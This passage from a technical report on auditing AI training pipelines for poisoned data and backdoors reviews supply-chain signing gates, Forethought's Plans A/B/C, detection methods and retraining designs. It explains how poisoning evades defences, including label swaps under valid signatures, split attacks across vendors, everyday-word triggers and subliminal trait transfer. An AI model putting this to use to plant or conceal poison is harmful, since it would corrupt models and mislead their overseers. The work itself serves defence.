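They plan to test the gate with a compromised package, malicious files from a model-sharing website, and models with planted backdoors. They would count a step of an attack as covered if at least one of the gate's rules fires. This measure could make the design look better than it is, because a rule that quarantines every unsigned model would "cover" an unsigned model with a backdoor but would also quarantine a clean one. The planned count of false alarms on clean files is therefore just as important.

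### Taking vendor C's data through the gate

The next table applies all twelve claims to vendor C's 40,000 preference pairs. The entries and results are invented. Tan and colleagues wrote the list mainly for models, so "settings" here means the settings C used to generate answers.

| Claim | Vendor C's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Training claims* | | |
| Data used | hashes of the prompts and answers; names teacher model B without a version | incomplete |
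| Code used | exact version of the program that assembled the pairs | passes |
| Packages and environment | a list of package versions | passes: none is known to be malicious |
| Settings | sampling settings for B's answers | recorded, but the company cannot confirm them |
| Computing equipment | C's own servers; nothing about the machines that ran B | incomplete |
| Record of the run | dates, a hash of the logs and a hash of the finished file | passes: the file's hash matches the delivery |
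| *Release claims* | | |
| Identity | "second delivery", signed by C | passes: the signature belongs to the expected account |
| File format | plain text | passes: loading it runs no code |
| Embedded code | none | passes: some answers contain code, but only as text |
| Scan results | no malware | passes: the company's own scan agrees |
| Evaluation | C's reviewers agreed with the labels on 392 of 400 random pairs | passes: the report matches its hash |
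| Permissions needed | read access to the file | passes: the company grants nothing more |

The gate quarantines the delivery because two entries are incomplete. C asks B's provider for the model's version, the dates of use and a statement about the machines. Once C adds these, the gate allows the data.

Suppose one of C's annotators swapped the labels on 200 pairs before C signed the file. Every result in the table would be the same, because the signature would be genuine, the hashes would match and the file would contain no malware. A random review of 400 pairs would include two of the swapped ones on average, and reviewers who already disagree with a few labels would have little reason to suspect an attack. Yet 200 pairs are 0.5% of the set, a proportion that was enough for one of Sanderson and colleagues' combined attacks.

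The gate also judges each delivery separately, so it has the same weakness as any stage-by-stage review. The company could help correct this by searching the gate's records for suppliers involved in more than one stage. It would find teacher model B listed for both the SFT examples and the preference pairs, and could then test the two datasets together. Tan and colleagues' design does not include this search, but it would be simple to add.

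### What a signature cannot show

A signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed, but not that it was harmless when signed. When Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing library, it promised that users could verify that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". A model that its developers unknowingly trained on poisoned data would also pass this check.

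The attack on the software company SolarWinds is the best-known example from ordinary software. According to SLSA's documentation, attackers installed an implant on the company's build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build. The company then signed the infected updates itself. The Coalition for Secure AI cites SolarWinds as a case of leaked signing keys, but if the attackers tampered with the product before the company signed it, protecting the keys better would not have helped.

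Software developers can reduce this risk by reviewing the source code, because a reviewer can read a program and work out what it will do with a given input. SLSA's principles include trusting code rather than individuals, because code is "static and analyzable". A dataset is also static, but it has no source code that sets out what the model will learn. A reviewer could read every one of Clarke and colleagues' number lists without discovering that they would help make a model answer in German.

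Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static scanning can't fully detect subtle backdoors. Their gate is better suited to detecting malicious code hidden in a model's files, because such code has features a scanner can recognise.

### Why training is hard to reproduce

Reproducible builds are another software safeguard, but they are difficult to apply to training. If two independent parties build a program from the same source code and get identical files, neither build platform is likely to have added anything. SLSA calls this a verified reproducible build and treats it as one way to meet its requirements.

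Two training runs on the same data usually don't produce identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 1 equals 1 when computed from left to right. If the computer adds −10²⁰ and 1 first, rounding loses the 1 and the total is 0. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and each small difference affects all later updates. Reinforcement learning adds more variation because the model randomly samples the answers it learns from.

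A different hash at the end of a repeated run is therefore no evidence of tampering. The auditor could accept small differences in the weights, but an attacker might then hide a change within the permitted range.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that the weights change too often during training to have a stable hash to check. They expect a complete record, with the weights, data batch, random seeds and optimizer state at every step, to create major storage problems. One copy of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 steps would need 14 terabytes for the weights alone. Saving occasional checkpoints and rerunning a few randomly chosen stretches of training between them would take less storage. This works best if the reruns reproduce the original training exactly.

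In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) made small-scale training exactly reproducible across three types of graphics processor. The trainer computes at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results, and saves the rounding decisions that an auditor needs to repeat the run. The researchers' language model, GPT-2, had 117 million weights, about a sixtieth as many as the smaller Olmo 3 model.

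Cryptographic proofs would let an auditor verify training without repeating it, but they take much more computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports a proving time of about 15 minutes for one training step of an image model with 10 million weights. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne still described repeatable training as a direction for research. An auditor of a large model should not expect a developer to offer either method.

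An exact repetition of the training run would show that the listed data and code produced the weights, which rules out an undeclared dataset or a later edit to them. It would not expose a backdoor in the listed data, because the repeated run would reproduce it.

### What different records allow an auditor to do

The easiest way to see the value of good records is to compare an auditor who has them with one who doesn't. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes three situations, called Plans A, B and C. This rough research note mainly concerns secret loyalties in future, much more capable models, but the comparison also applies to ordinary backdoors.

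| Plan | What the company does | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | keeps tamper-proof records of all training data, audits the model and prevents anyone from swapping it | search the data before training, and use the saved data to guide tests of the finished model |
| B | audits the model and prevents swapping | test the model that people use, without knowing what data trained it |
| C | audits the model only | test one model, without assurance that people use the same one |

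Under Plan B, an auditor has to find a trigger that could be almost any text. Forethought proposes research on whether auditors could remove an unknown trigger by training in several known ones and then training them all out. It is too early to rely on this method, because it depends on the removal carrying over to a trigger the auditor has never seen.

Under Plan C, swapping in another model after the audit would be easier for an attacker than poisoning data, and better auditing methods would not prevent this. The remedy is ordinary security, such as regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the audited one. An attacker could also change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, so the company has to protect that as well.

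The Forethought note gives one researcher's impression, not based on a survey or inspection, that the leading AI companies are currently in the position of Plan C. It recommends Plan A as the long-term solution and suggests giving about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Plan B gets the largest share because companies may not have Plan A's records in place if AI advances quickly.

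The example company can record all its post-training data, but it can't fully reach Plan A because the base-model developer hasn't published what went into the base model. An auditor would have Plan A's advantages when investigating vendors A, C and D, but only Plan B's when investigating the base model. Recording teacher model B's answers would help the auditor find visible poison, but not a trait that B passed on through innocent-looking text.

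Plan A also requires the company to save the data it creates during training, including the answers a model writes in reinforcement learning. Forethought warns that an attacker with access to a partly trained model might use it to design poisoned data that looks harmless. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of text generated by the model being trained or a closely related one, because hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base model.

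### Guidance and law

In addition to record-keeping, Banerjee and Aarne propose planting known malicious examples in incoming data to confirm that the filters still catch them. If the examples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filters. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams, so that no single insider can design poisoned data that passes every filter. They admit that this slows work down and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system.

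Their four recommendations to the US government are:

- to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies attack AI companies' infrastructure and private specialists try to poison their models;
- to publish voluntary security standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- to set up a centre where AI companies and security agencies share information about threats;
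- to start research programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems that may be compromised.

The proposed standards would have three levels. The lowest would protect against about ten experienced attackers with up to $1 million, the next against about 100 people with up to $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people working for years with close to $1 billion. Banerjee and Aarne think only the lowest is achievable without further research.

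In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends hashes to detect altered data, digital signatures on revisions, and an append-only record of where data came from and how it changed. It also advises customers to consider asking data and model suppliers to formally certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate has limited value because it covers only known compromises, so a supplier can honestly sign it without having looked very hard.

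NIST's Special Publication 800-218A (2024) extends the agency's general advice on secure software development to generative AI. It recommends checking data for signs of poisoning and tampering before any training, including fine-tuning, and tracking the data's provenance where known. These checks go further than signing because they involve examining the data's contents, but the publication does not provide a reliable method for finding a backdoor.

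All of this is guidance, which a company may ignore unless a contract or regulation requires it. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against attempts to poison their training data or pretrained components, although the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The article doesn't prescribe signatures or any of the formats described here.

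The U.S. laws that Banerjee and Aarne discuss punish attackers rather than requiring precautions. They think the Economic Espionage Act would apply to an attack involving a foreign government, and that prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases. As far as they know, no court has decided whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them.

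### What companies say they do

The clearest public commitment is to signing finished models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA is describing its own practice, but outsiders can check part of the claim by downloading models and verifying their signatures. The OpenSSF reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the signing format. Neither announcement includes information on how carefully anyone checked the training data.

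Employees of Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft also worked on the guidance in *Signing ML Artifacts*, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs the coalition's technical steering committee. This shows that the companies are interested in the subject, but it doesn't show that they follow the recommendations for their own post-training data. Banerjee and Aarne think industry pays too little attention to integrity and that work on protecting model weights from theft is further along.

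An auditor can verify a stated practice by testing it. In the example pipeline, the auditor could choose one preference-training run and ask the company to produce the signed record for every input within a day. The auditor could then rerun the filter on vendor C's original file and compare the hashes. With the company's permission, the auditor could also change one harmless example in a test copy of the dataset and try to start a training run on that copy. If the run starts without an alarm, the company is recording hashes but not checking them.

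## Inspecting the training data

To find out whether vendor C's signed preference pairs are harmless, an auditor has to examine their contents. It makes sense to start with methods that need only the data and some time, then move on to those that need other models or training records.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it finds best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | the data | reviewers' time | common, visible poison |
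| Rules and statistics | a list of patterns, or a trusted dataset for comparison | little computing | repeated rare strings |
| Review by a language model | a trusted model and instructions | checking false alarms | harmful or odd content |
| Comparison with a reward model | a reward model trained on other data | checking honest disagreements | swapped preference labels |
| Data attribution | the data, saved checkpoints and a known bad behaviour | heavy computing | examples behind that behaviour |

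### Random sampling

Reading a random sample requires no guess about what an attacker did, and it shows the auditor what ordinary examples look like. If a dataset has N examples, k of them poisoned, and a reviewer reads n at random, the chance that the sample contains no poison is roughly:

P(none) = (1 − n/N)ᵏ

When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of their 4,500 refusal examples, the full SFT set of 24,500 contained about 23 poisoned examples. A random sample of 300 from the full set would include no poisoned examples about 75% of the time. If the reviewer recognised only half of the poisoned examples, the chance of finding none would rise to about 87%.

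The sample would need about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example, and reading them at a minute each would take 50 hours. Finding no poison in a sample of 300 shows only that the poison rate is probably below 1%. One per cent of this dataset is 245 examples, more than ten times as many as the attacker used.

Sampling only the harmful requests would be far more efficient. A sample of 300 of those 4,500 examples would have about an 80% chance of including at least one poisoned example, and a sample of about 550 would have a 95% chance. This works only if the auditor selects examples by the request and ignores the answer. The attacker replaced refusals with harmful answers, so a sample of refusals would miss every poisoned example.

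### Rules and statistical filters

The same attack suggests a simple rule of flagging any harmful request that is not refused. A program that reliably recognised harmful requests and refusals would find all 23 examples. The rule is harder to apply to real datasets, because many requests are borderline and good answers to them may be partly helpful. Rules take very little compute to run, even on pretraining data, but somebody has to think of each one in advance.

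Statistical filters require less foresight. A word-frequency filter counts how often each word appears in a new dataset and compares the counts with those from a trusted dataset. It flags examples containing any word that is common in the new dataset but almost absent from the trusted one.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on a public backdoor dataset with a rare string as the trigger, where it flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. The paper also tested it on a dataset about Israeli dishes that looks innocuous but changes how a model behaves on other subjects. The filter flagged nothing there, even though the researchers had tuned it to that attack.

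A trigger made of everyday words could also get past a filter that counts single words. Counting longer phrases would help, since the same five-word phrase in 23 unrelated requests is unusual even if each word is common. An attacker can respond by varying the wording or using a topic as the trigger.

Other filters convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for outliers. The spectral signatures method, for instance, finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and flags the examples furthest along it. This works if the poisoned examples form a distinct group, but if they resemble the clean ones, the method may flag a harmless minority instead, such as the only medical questions in the set.

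### Review by a language model

A language model can read every example and doesn't need a list of suspicious words. Draganov and colleagues tested this approach in two ways. In the first, the model had no information about the attack. It read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and flagged every example that matched one. In the second, the model received a full description of the attack. The table compares the results with those of the word-frequency filter.

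| Dataset | Filters tuned to the attack? | Word-frequency filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | no | 3.6% false alarms | 7.8% false alarms |
| Backdoor with a rare string | no | caught 100%, no false alarms | caught 100%, 6.0% false alarms |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | yes | caught 100%, no false alarms | caught 100%, 0.07% false alarms |
| Israeli dishes | yes | caught none, no false alarms | caught 100%, no false alarms |

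The 6.0% makes the language model look slightly worse than it was, because some of the examples it flagged contained harmful answers but no trigger. The bottom two rows show what a well-informed reviewer can do. In a further test, GPT-5 separated 1,035 coded examples from 1,035 ordinary ones without a mistake, but the researchers had given it the attack description and the codebook for the hidden messages, which is more information than an auditor will usually have.

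A reader tried a vague warning in a less formal test, described in a comment on the LessWrong post *subliminal learning across models*. The reader told the model Claude that three datasets might be poisoned and asked what the poison was. Claude identified the purpose of one. It also called the other two poisoned but gave the wrong purpose for both. The reader doesn't mention trying a clean dataset, so Claude might have called any dataset poisoned after such a question.

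Better instructions may help reviewers catch some attacks. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* notes that once people understand how models generalise, they get better at spotting data that causes emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly much more widely. Reviewers may notice more if they ask what kind of character would write these answers than if they check each answer for errors.

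### How many alarms are real

Poison is usually rare, so even a good monitor will flag more clean examples than poisoned ones. Let p be the poison rate, R the monitor's recall (the share of poisoned examples it flags) and F the share of clean examples it flags. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, is:

Precision = R·p / [R·p + F·(1 − p)]

Suppose a monitor with 80% recall checks vendor C's 40,000 pairs. In the first two rows, it flags 2% of clean pairs. In the last two, it flags 7.8%, the rate Draganov and colleagues measured on clean data.

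| Poison rate | False alarms on clean pairs | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 320 | 792 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 32 | 799 | 4% |
| 1% | 7.8% | 320 | 3,089 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 7.8% | 32 | 3,117 | 1% |

Tests with a high poison rate make monitors look better than they would be in practice. At 3.125%, the lowest rate mentioned earlier for the narrow secret-loyalty models, the monitor in the first two rows would have a precision of 56%.

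At the other extreme, *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that degraded a medical model's answers by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the tokens. If the same share of documents were poisoned, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be real.

Human review is likely to cost more than running the monitor. If each pair has 1,000 tokens and the monitor costs $1 per million tokens, reading all 40,000 pairs costs $40. Checking the 1,112 pairs flagged in the first row would take a person 37 hours at two minutes each. Monitoring pretraining data would cost far more. At the same price, reading Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens once would cost $5.9 million.

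The company could skip the checking and delete everything the monitor flags. In the first row, that would remove less than 3% of the data but leave 80 poisoned pairs. It would also destroy evidence, so the company should keep a copy of what it deletes and a record of who supplied it.

A second monitor could check what the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the 1,112 flagged pairs would shrink to 256 poisoned and about 16 clean ones, a precision of 94%, but recall would fall to 64%. Two language models are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, because both may wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless examples. A language model and a word-frequency filter would probably work better together.

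### Checking preference labels

Preference data can legitimately contain a harmful answer as the worse one in a pair, so the auditor has to check the label. One way is to score both answers with a reward model trained on other data, and flag the pair if the answer marked as worse scores much higher than the one marked as better.

Honest annotators will sometimes disagree with the reward model. The usual reward-model loss assumes that an annotator chooses the lower-scoring answer with probability σ(−d), where d is the gap between the scores. This probability is about 12% for a gap of 2 points and 1.8% for a gap of 4.

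Suppose someone swapped the labels on 200 of vendor C's pairs, all within a group of 10,000 pairs that have the same gap. With a gap of 4 points, the check would flag about 196 swapped pairs and 176 honest disagreements. With a gap of 2 points, it would flag about 176 swapped pairs and 1,168 honest disagreements. The check therefore works best when one answer is clearly better, which is usually the case when one refuses a dangerous request and the other complies.

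Sanderson and colleagues used a clean reward model to score finished models' answers, and the scores revealed the successful attacks. This supports the method indirectly, but they did not use the reward model to check preference labels, so their results don't give a detection rate for this method.

The reward model also has to be independent of the data it checks. Holding out the pairs being checked may not be enough. If the company splits C's pairs into five parts, trains a reward model on four and uses it to check the fifth, about 160 of the 200 swapped pairs will be in the training data each time. If the swapped pairs share a trigger, the reward model may learn to agree with their labels. A public reward model avoids this only if its training data shares no ancestor with C's.

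The example pipeline allows a simpler check, because a small public model wrote every worse answer and none of the better ones. If C recorded the source of each answer, the auditor can search for pairs in which the small model's answer is marked as better. This would find the swapped labels without a reward model, as long as the attacker had not also changed those records.

Neither check would help if all the labels were correct and the attacker had only chosen which pairs to include. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) studied this possibility with a model that learned to favour owls from pairs selected from existing preference datasets. To detect biased selection, an auditor needs the full collection the vendor chose from and the rule it used to choose.

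### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a behaviour, so auditors can use it only after they have found the behaviour. The most direct method is to retrain the model without each example in turn and see whether the behaviour becomes less likely. For the example pipeline's SFT set, that would take 25,000 training runs.

A cheaper method uses gradients. An example's gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how the loss on that example changes as the weight changes. In its simplest form, training on example i moves the weights by −η·gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient and η is the learning rate. If g_bad is the gradient for the bad answer, the loss on that answer changes by approximately:

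Change in loss = −η · (gᵢ · g_bad)

The auditor calculates gᵢ · g_bad by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a model with only two weights, suppose g_bad is (3, −1). An example with gradient (2, 0) scores 6, so training on it made the bad answer more likely. An example with gradient (0, 2) scores −2, so training on it made the bad answer less likely. Gradients change during training, so the auditor repeats this at several saved checkpoints and adds the scores.

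For a model with 7 billion weights, each gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of the 25,000 SFT examples would take 350 terabytes. Compressing each gradient to 10,000 numbers would reduce the total to half a gigabyte, but it would make the gradients less accurate, and the computer would still have to calculate every gradient in full.

The scores could be useful for data that looks harmless, because they do not depend on whether a person can see anything wrong with an example. If thousands of examples each have a tiny effect, the auditor should compare whole batches. As an invented example, suppose each of teacher model B's 5,000 SFT answers adds 0.001 to a score, but random variation between answers is about 0.01. The effect would not stand out in any single answer, but it would in the average over all 5,000, which varies by only about 0.00014. A real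 comparison would need a clean batch of similar answers as a control.

A high score shows that an example influenced the model, but the example may still be clean. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with number lists, the model answered in German only after the researchers added clean lists to the poisoned ones. Attribution might reasonably give those clean lists high scores. The method also adds up the examples' separate effects, so, like separate tests, it can miss an interaction between two stages.

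Draganov and colleagues recommend research on a related approach, analysing the concepts that training data encourages inside a model. This could give the auditor a lead before anyone has seen the model misbehave.

### Inspecting all suppliers' data together

An auditor who uses these methods on one delivery at a time may dismiss a weak signal that appears in several. The company already holds all its suppliers' files, so it can inspect them together as follows:

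- Put every example in one table, with its supplier, stage, prompt and answer, and whether training rewards or discourages the answer. Include the prompts, answer keys and saved answers from reinforcement learning.
- For each supplier, list the phrases, topics and named people that go with unusual treatment.
- Look for entries that appear on more than one supplier's list.
- Search all the data for each entry that looks suspicious, including in batches that seemed clean.

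Unusual treatment looks different at each stage. In SFT data, it might be a harmful request that gets a helpful answer, or answers that always praise a particular politician. In preference data, it might be a phrase that often appears where the label and an independent reward model disagree. In reinforcement learning, it might be a phrase that appears only in prompts that combine two unrelated tasks.

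Comparing the lists of unusual phrases from different vendors can remove many false alarms. Suppose the auditor checks the same 10,000 phrases in vendor A's and vendor C's data, and 1% look unusual in each by chance. Each list then has about 100 false alarms. If these are independent, only about one phrase will appear on both lists by chance. Five vendors make ten pairs, so the auditor should expect about ten chance matches across all of them.

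In practice there will be more matches, because suppliers' data is not independent. Teacher model B's habits would appear in both the SFT examples and the preference pairs, and two vendors might have copied the same public dataset. The inventory can help explain these matches. The auditor can also check whether the same pattern appears in a dataset that none of the suppliers worked on.

The last step is particularly useful when one stage contains much more poison than another. If Sanderson and colleagues' split attack had used a preference set the size of vendor C's, the phrase would have appeared in 400 pairs but only about 23 SFT examples. An auditor who found it in the pairs could search the SFT data for it and find all of those examples in seconds.

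Experiments support some of this. The filters that Draganov and colleagues tested look across many examples and worked well on ordinary attacks, but each test used a single dataset. The case for comparing suppliers is an inference from Sanderson and colleagues' finding that attacks combined well when they used the same trigger and poorly when they used different ones. If that holds more generally, an effective compound attack will often leave the same phrase or topic in two places. Neither study measured how often a search across suppliers would find it.

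Pooling also works only for data the company has. If a base-model developer put a fictional character in its unpublished pretraining data, and a vendor's SFT examples later led the model to imitate that character, the company would have the SFT examples but not the pretraining data about the character.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Searching for suspicious content works only if there is something to see. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, using a teacher model that favoured owls and wrote only number sequences. A student model trained on the numbers came to favour owls too. The effect also occurred with a teacher that behaved badly in general.

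*Subliminal Learning*, a summary of the research for LessWrong readers, reports that language models asked to classify the data could not reliably detect the hidden traits. Vir and Bhatnagar excluded numbers with bad associations, such as 666, before training GPT-2 on their number sequences, but the model still acquired the trait.

The original research suggested a reassuring condition, which was that teacher and student had to share a base model. Anthropic's account of it reports that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. Other 2026 work supports the condition:

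- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a teacher's skill at counting letters passed to a student of the same model through answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.
- *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued on theoretical grounds that the two models must start from the same initial weights.

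Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) then reported exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained small base models as students on number sequences from teachers with various animal preferences, and compared these students with controls. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student's preference was stronger than every control's. All rows except the last are for Pythia models.

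| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger and more reliable. The medians leave out unsuccessful runs, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller. But there were outliers, including one student with different initial weights and data order that showed an increase of 61.1 points.

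Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. Feng and colleagues got a similar result with 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with all its weights trained named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest LoRA setting. But with 500,000 sequences, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full training in a small model.

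Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting how a model can change, or giving it more varied data, favours simple solutions, and that the teacher's preference is one such solution. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples. They advise auditors to consider how a developer will use synthetic data, because the same dataset can have almost no effect with one training method and a strong effect with another.

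The student's system prompt also matters. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a certain system prompt, and it named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with a different one. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt for training and testing, so their results don't contradict this.

Later work has thus found subliminal learning under a wider range of conditions, although it remains strongest between copies of one model. Most experiments also involve simple traits, which Nature Asia's summary of Cloud and colleagues' paper lists as a limitation and the letter-counting result only begins to address. The most useful question about teacher model B is whether it shares a checkpoint with the company's base model, because reading B's answers offers much less assurance if it does.

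Statistics can sometimes detect the signal. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. An auditor with a clean copy of the teacher could compare its number frequencies with those in the delivered data. A difference would show that something had changed the teacher's output, but not what the student would learn from it.

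On-policy distillation leaves even less to inspect, because the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that the teacher's preferences still passed to the student, and that a few hundred distinct texts had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Because the text came from the student, an auditor would also need the teacher's probabilities, which did contain a clue. Words related to the preferred animal were among the teacher's ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as they were among the untuned model's.

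Data poisoning can exploit similar effects. In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues reported that the poison in their Phantom Transfer attack survived 11 data-level defences, and they recommended auditing the trained model as well as the data. The 11 defences appear to include a control that deleted a random tenth of the data, but they also include filters with far more information about the attack than a real auditor would have. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether people could spot the poison. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces of it in the text, and that human readers and language models could often identify these traces.

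## Running test trainings to find which suppliers matter together

An auditor can find out how several suppliers' inputs act together by replacing some of them with trusted ones, retraining the model and comparing the results. Training is expensive, so the auditor has to choose carefully which combinations to test.

### Three ways to choose the runs

Each of the example pipeline's five suppliers can provide the real input or give way to a trusted substitute, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible versions of the pipeline. An auditor can choose among them in three ways:

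- *Add one.* Start with substitutes for everything and put in one real supplier at a time. This takes five runs plus a baseline with no real suppliers.
- *Leave one out.* Start with the real pipeline and replace one supplier at a time. This takes five runs plus a baseline, which is the model the company already has. Leaving out every pair as well takes ten more runs.
- *Vary several at once.* A full factorial design trains all 32 versions, and a fractional one trains a balanced selection of them.

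Developers already add one source at a time to judge data quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes small trial runs in which half the data came from a mixture the developers had used before and half from a new source. This can reveal a source that is bad or works poorly with the old mixture, but no run includes two new sources.

### What each design catches

Adding one supplier at a time repeats the error of stage-by-stage review, because it measures only S(a, 0) and S(0, b). Leaving one out measures something else, as the interaction formula shows when rearranged:

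S(a, b) − S(0, b) = [S(a, 0) − S(0, 0)] + I

The left side is the fall in the attack success rate when the auditor replaces vendor A's data. The right side is the effect of A's poison alone plus its interaction with vendor C's. The rates in this table are invented.

| Real data in the run | Success if the attack needs both vendors | Success if either vendor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| neither vendor's | 1% | 1% |
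| A's only | 4% | 80% |
| C's only | 3% | 80% |
| both | 80% | 80% |
| Fall when the auditor leaves A out | 77 points | 0 points |

If the attack needs both vendors, A's own effect is 3 points and the interaction is 74, so leaving out either A or C stops the attack. If either vendor alone is enough, A's own effect is 79 points and the interaction is −79. These cancel, so both vendors look harmless when left out one at a time. Adding one vendor at a time would expose that attack.

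Using both designs can still miss which vendors matter together. Suppose an attack works with poison from any two of vendors A, C and D. Poison from one vendor alone has no effect, and leaving out any one vendor doesn't stop the attack because the other two are enough.

| Design | Runs, with baseline | Both of two needed | Either of two enough | Any two of three enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | 6 | misses | catches | misses |
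| Leave one out | 6 | catches | misses | misses |
| Leave out one, then every pair | 16 | catches | catches | catches |
| All combinations | 32 | catches | catches | catches |

These results follow from the formula and assume that the auditor can measure the attack. Nobody appears to have tested the designs on a pipeline with several poisoned suppliers. In the closest experiment, Sanderson and colleagues used a two-factor factorial design, varying the amounts of SFT and preference poison together.

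### Support from other experiments

Research on model design gives some evidence for testing combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) compared five changes to a small language model by training 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two random seeds (numbers that set a run's random choices, such as the initial weights). Most of the improvements added up, but one change, an attention gate, lowered the model's loss by 0.019 when added to the plain baseline and made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations.

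Halving the number of runs makes some effects impossible to tell apart. In Sengupta's design, the joint effect of any two components looks the same as the joint effect of the other three. This matters little if three-way effects are small, but an attacker may deliberately create a large one.

Sengupta chose the combinations with an odd number of changes. The combinations with an even number would suit an audit better, because they include the all-trusted baseline, every pair of real suppliers and all five leave-one-out runs. An attack that needs both vendors A and C will appear in the four runs that contain both, while an attack that needs only one of them will appear in every run except the four that contain neither. An attack that needs three particular suppliers will appear in just two runs, so the auditor should look at each run as well as the averages.

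The same shortcut works less well with four suppliers. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four parts of a coding agent in eight of the 16 possible combinations. It varied several parts at once because changing one at a time cannot reveal parts that help only together. But in a half design with four factors, each pair's joint effect cannot be distinguished from that of the other pair, so an auditor might learn that two suppliers matter together without learning which two.

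Group testing may seem attractive when there are dozens of vendors, because it tests several suspects at once and clears them all if the result is clean. If one of 50 vendors is malicious and acts alone, about six tests can find it, since each test halves the list. *FedGT* (2023) applies group testing with overlapping groups to identify malicious participants in federated learning. *SMTFL* (2025) scores participants in groups of three and then regroups them, so that honest participants don't keep a bad score caused by a malicious partner.

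When an attack is compound, a clean test result for a group of vendors doesn't clear each member. A group that contains vendor A but not vendor C may test clean even though A's data is poisoned, because the attack needs both vendors' data. Group testing is therefore useful for finding a single culprit but unreliable for ruling out two who depend on each other.

Another possibility is to estimate the interaction without retraining. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, start from the usual method of adding up each example's separate influence, and include a second term:

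Change in f after removing group S ≈ (1/N) ∇f · u + (1/2N²) uᵀHu

Here f is the loss on some behaviour, N is the number of training examples, and ∇f is the gradient of f. The vector u combines the removed examples' estimated effects on the weights, and H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If S contains data from vendors A and C, then u = u_A + u_C, and expanding the second term gives the cross term (1/N²) u_AᵀHu_C, which is the estimated interaction between the two vendors.

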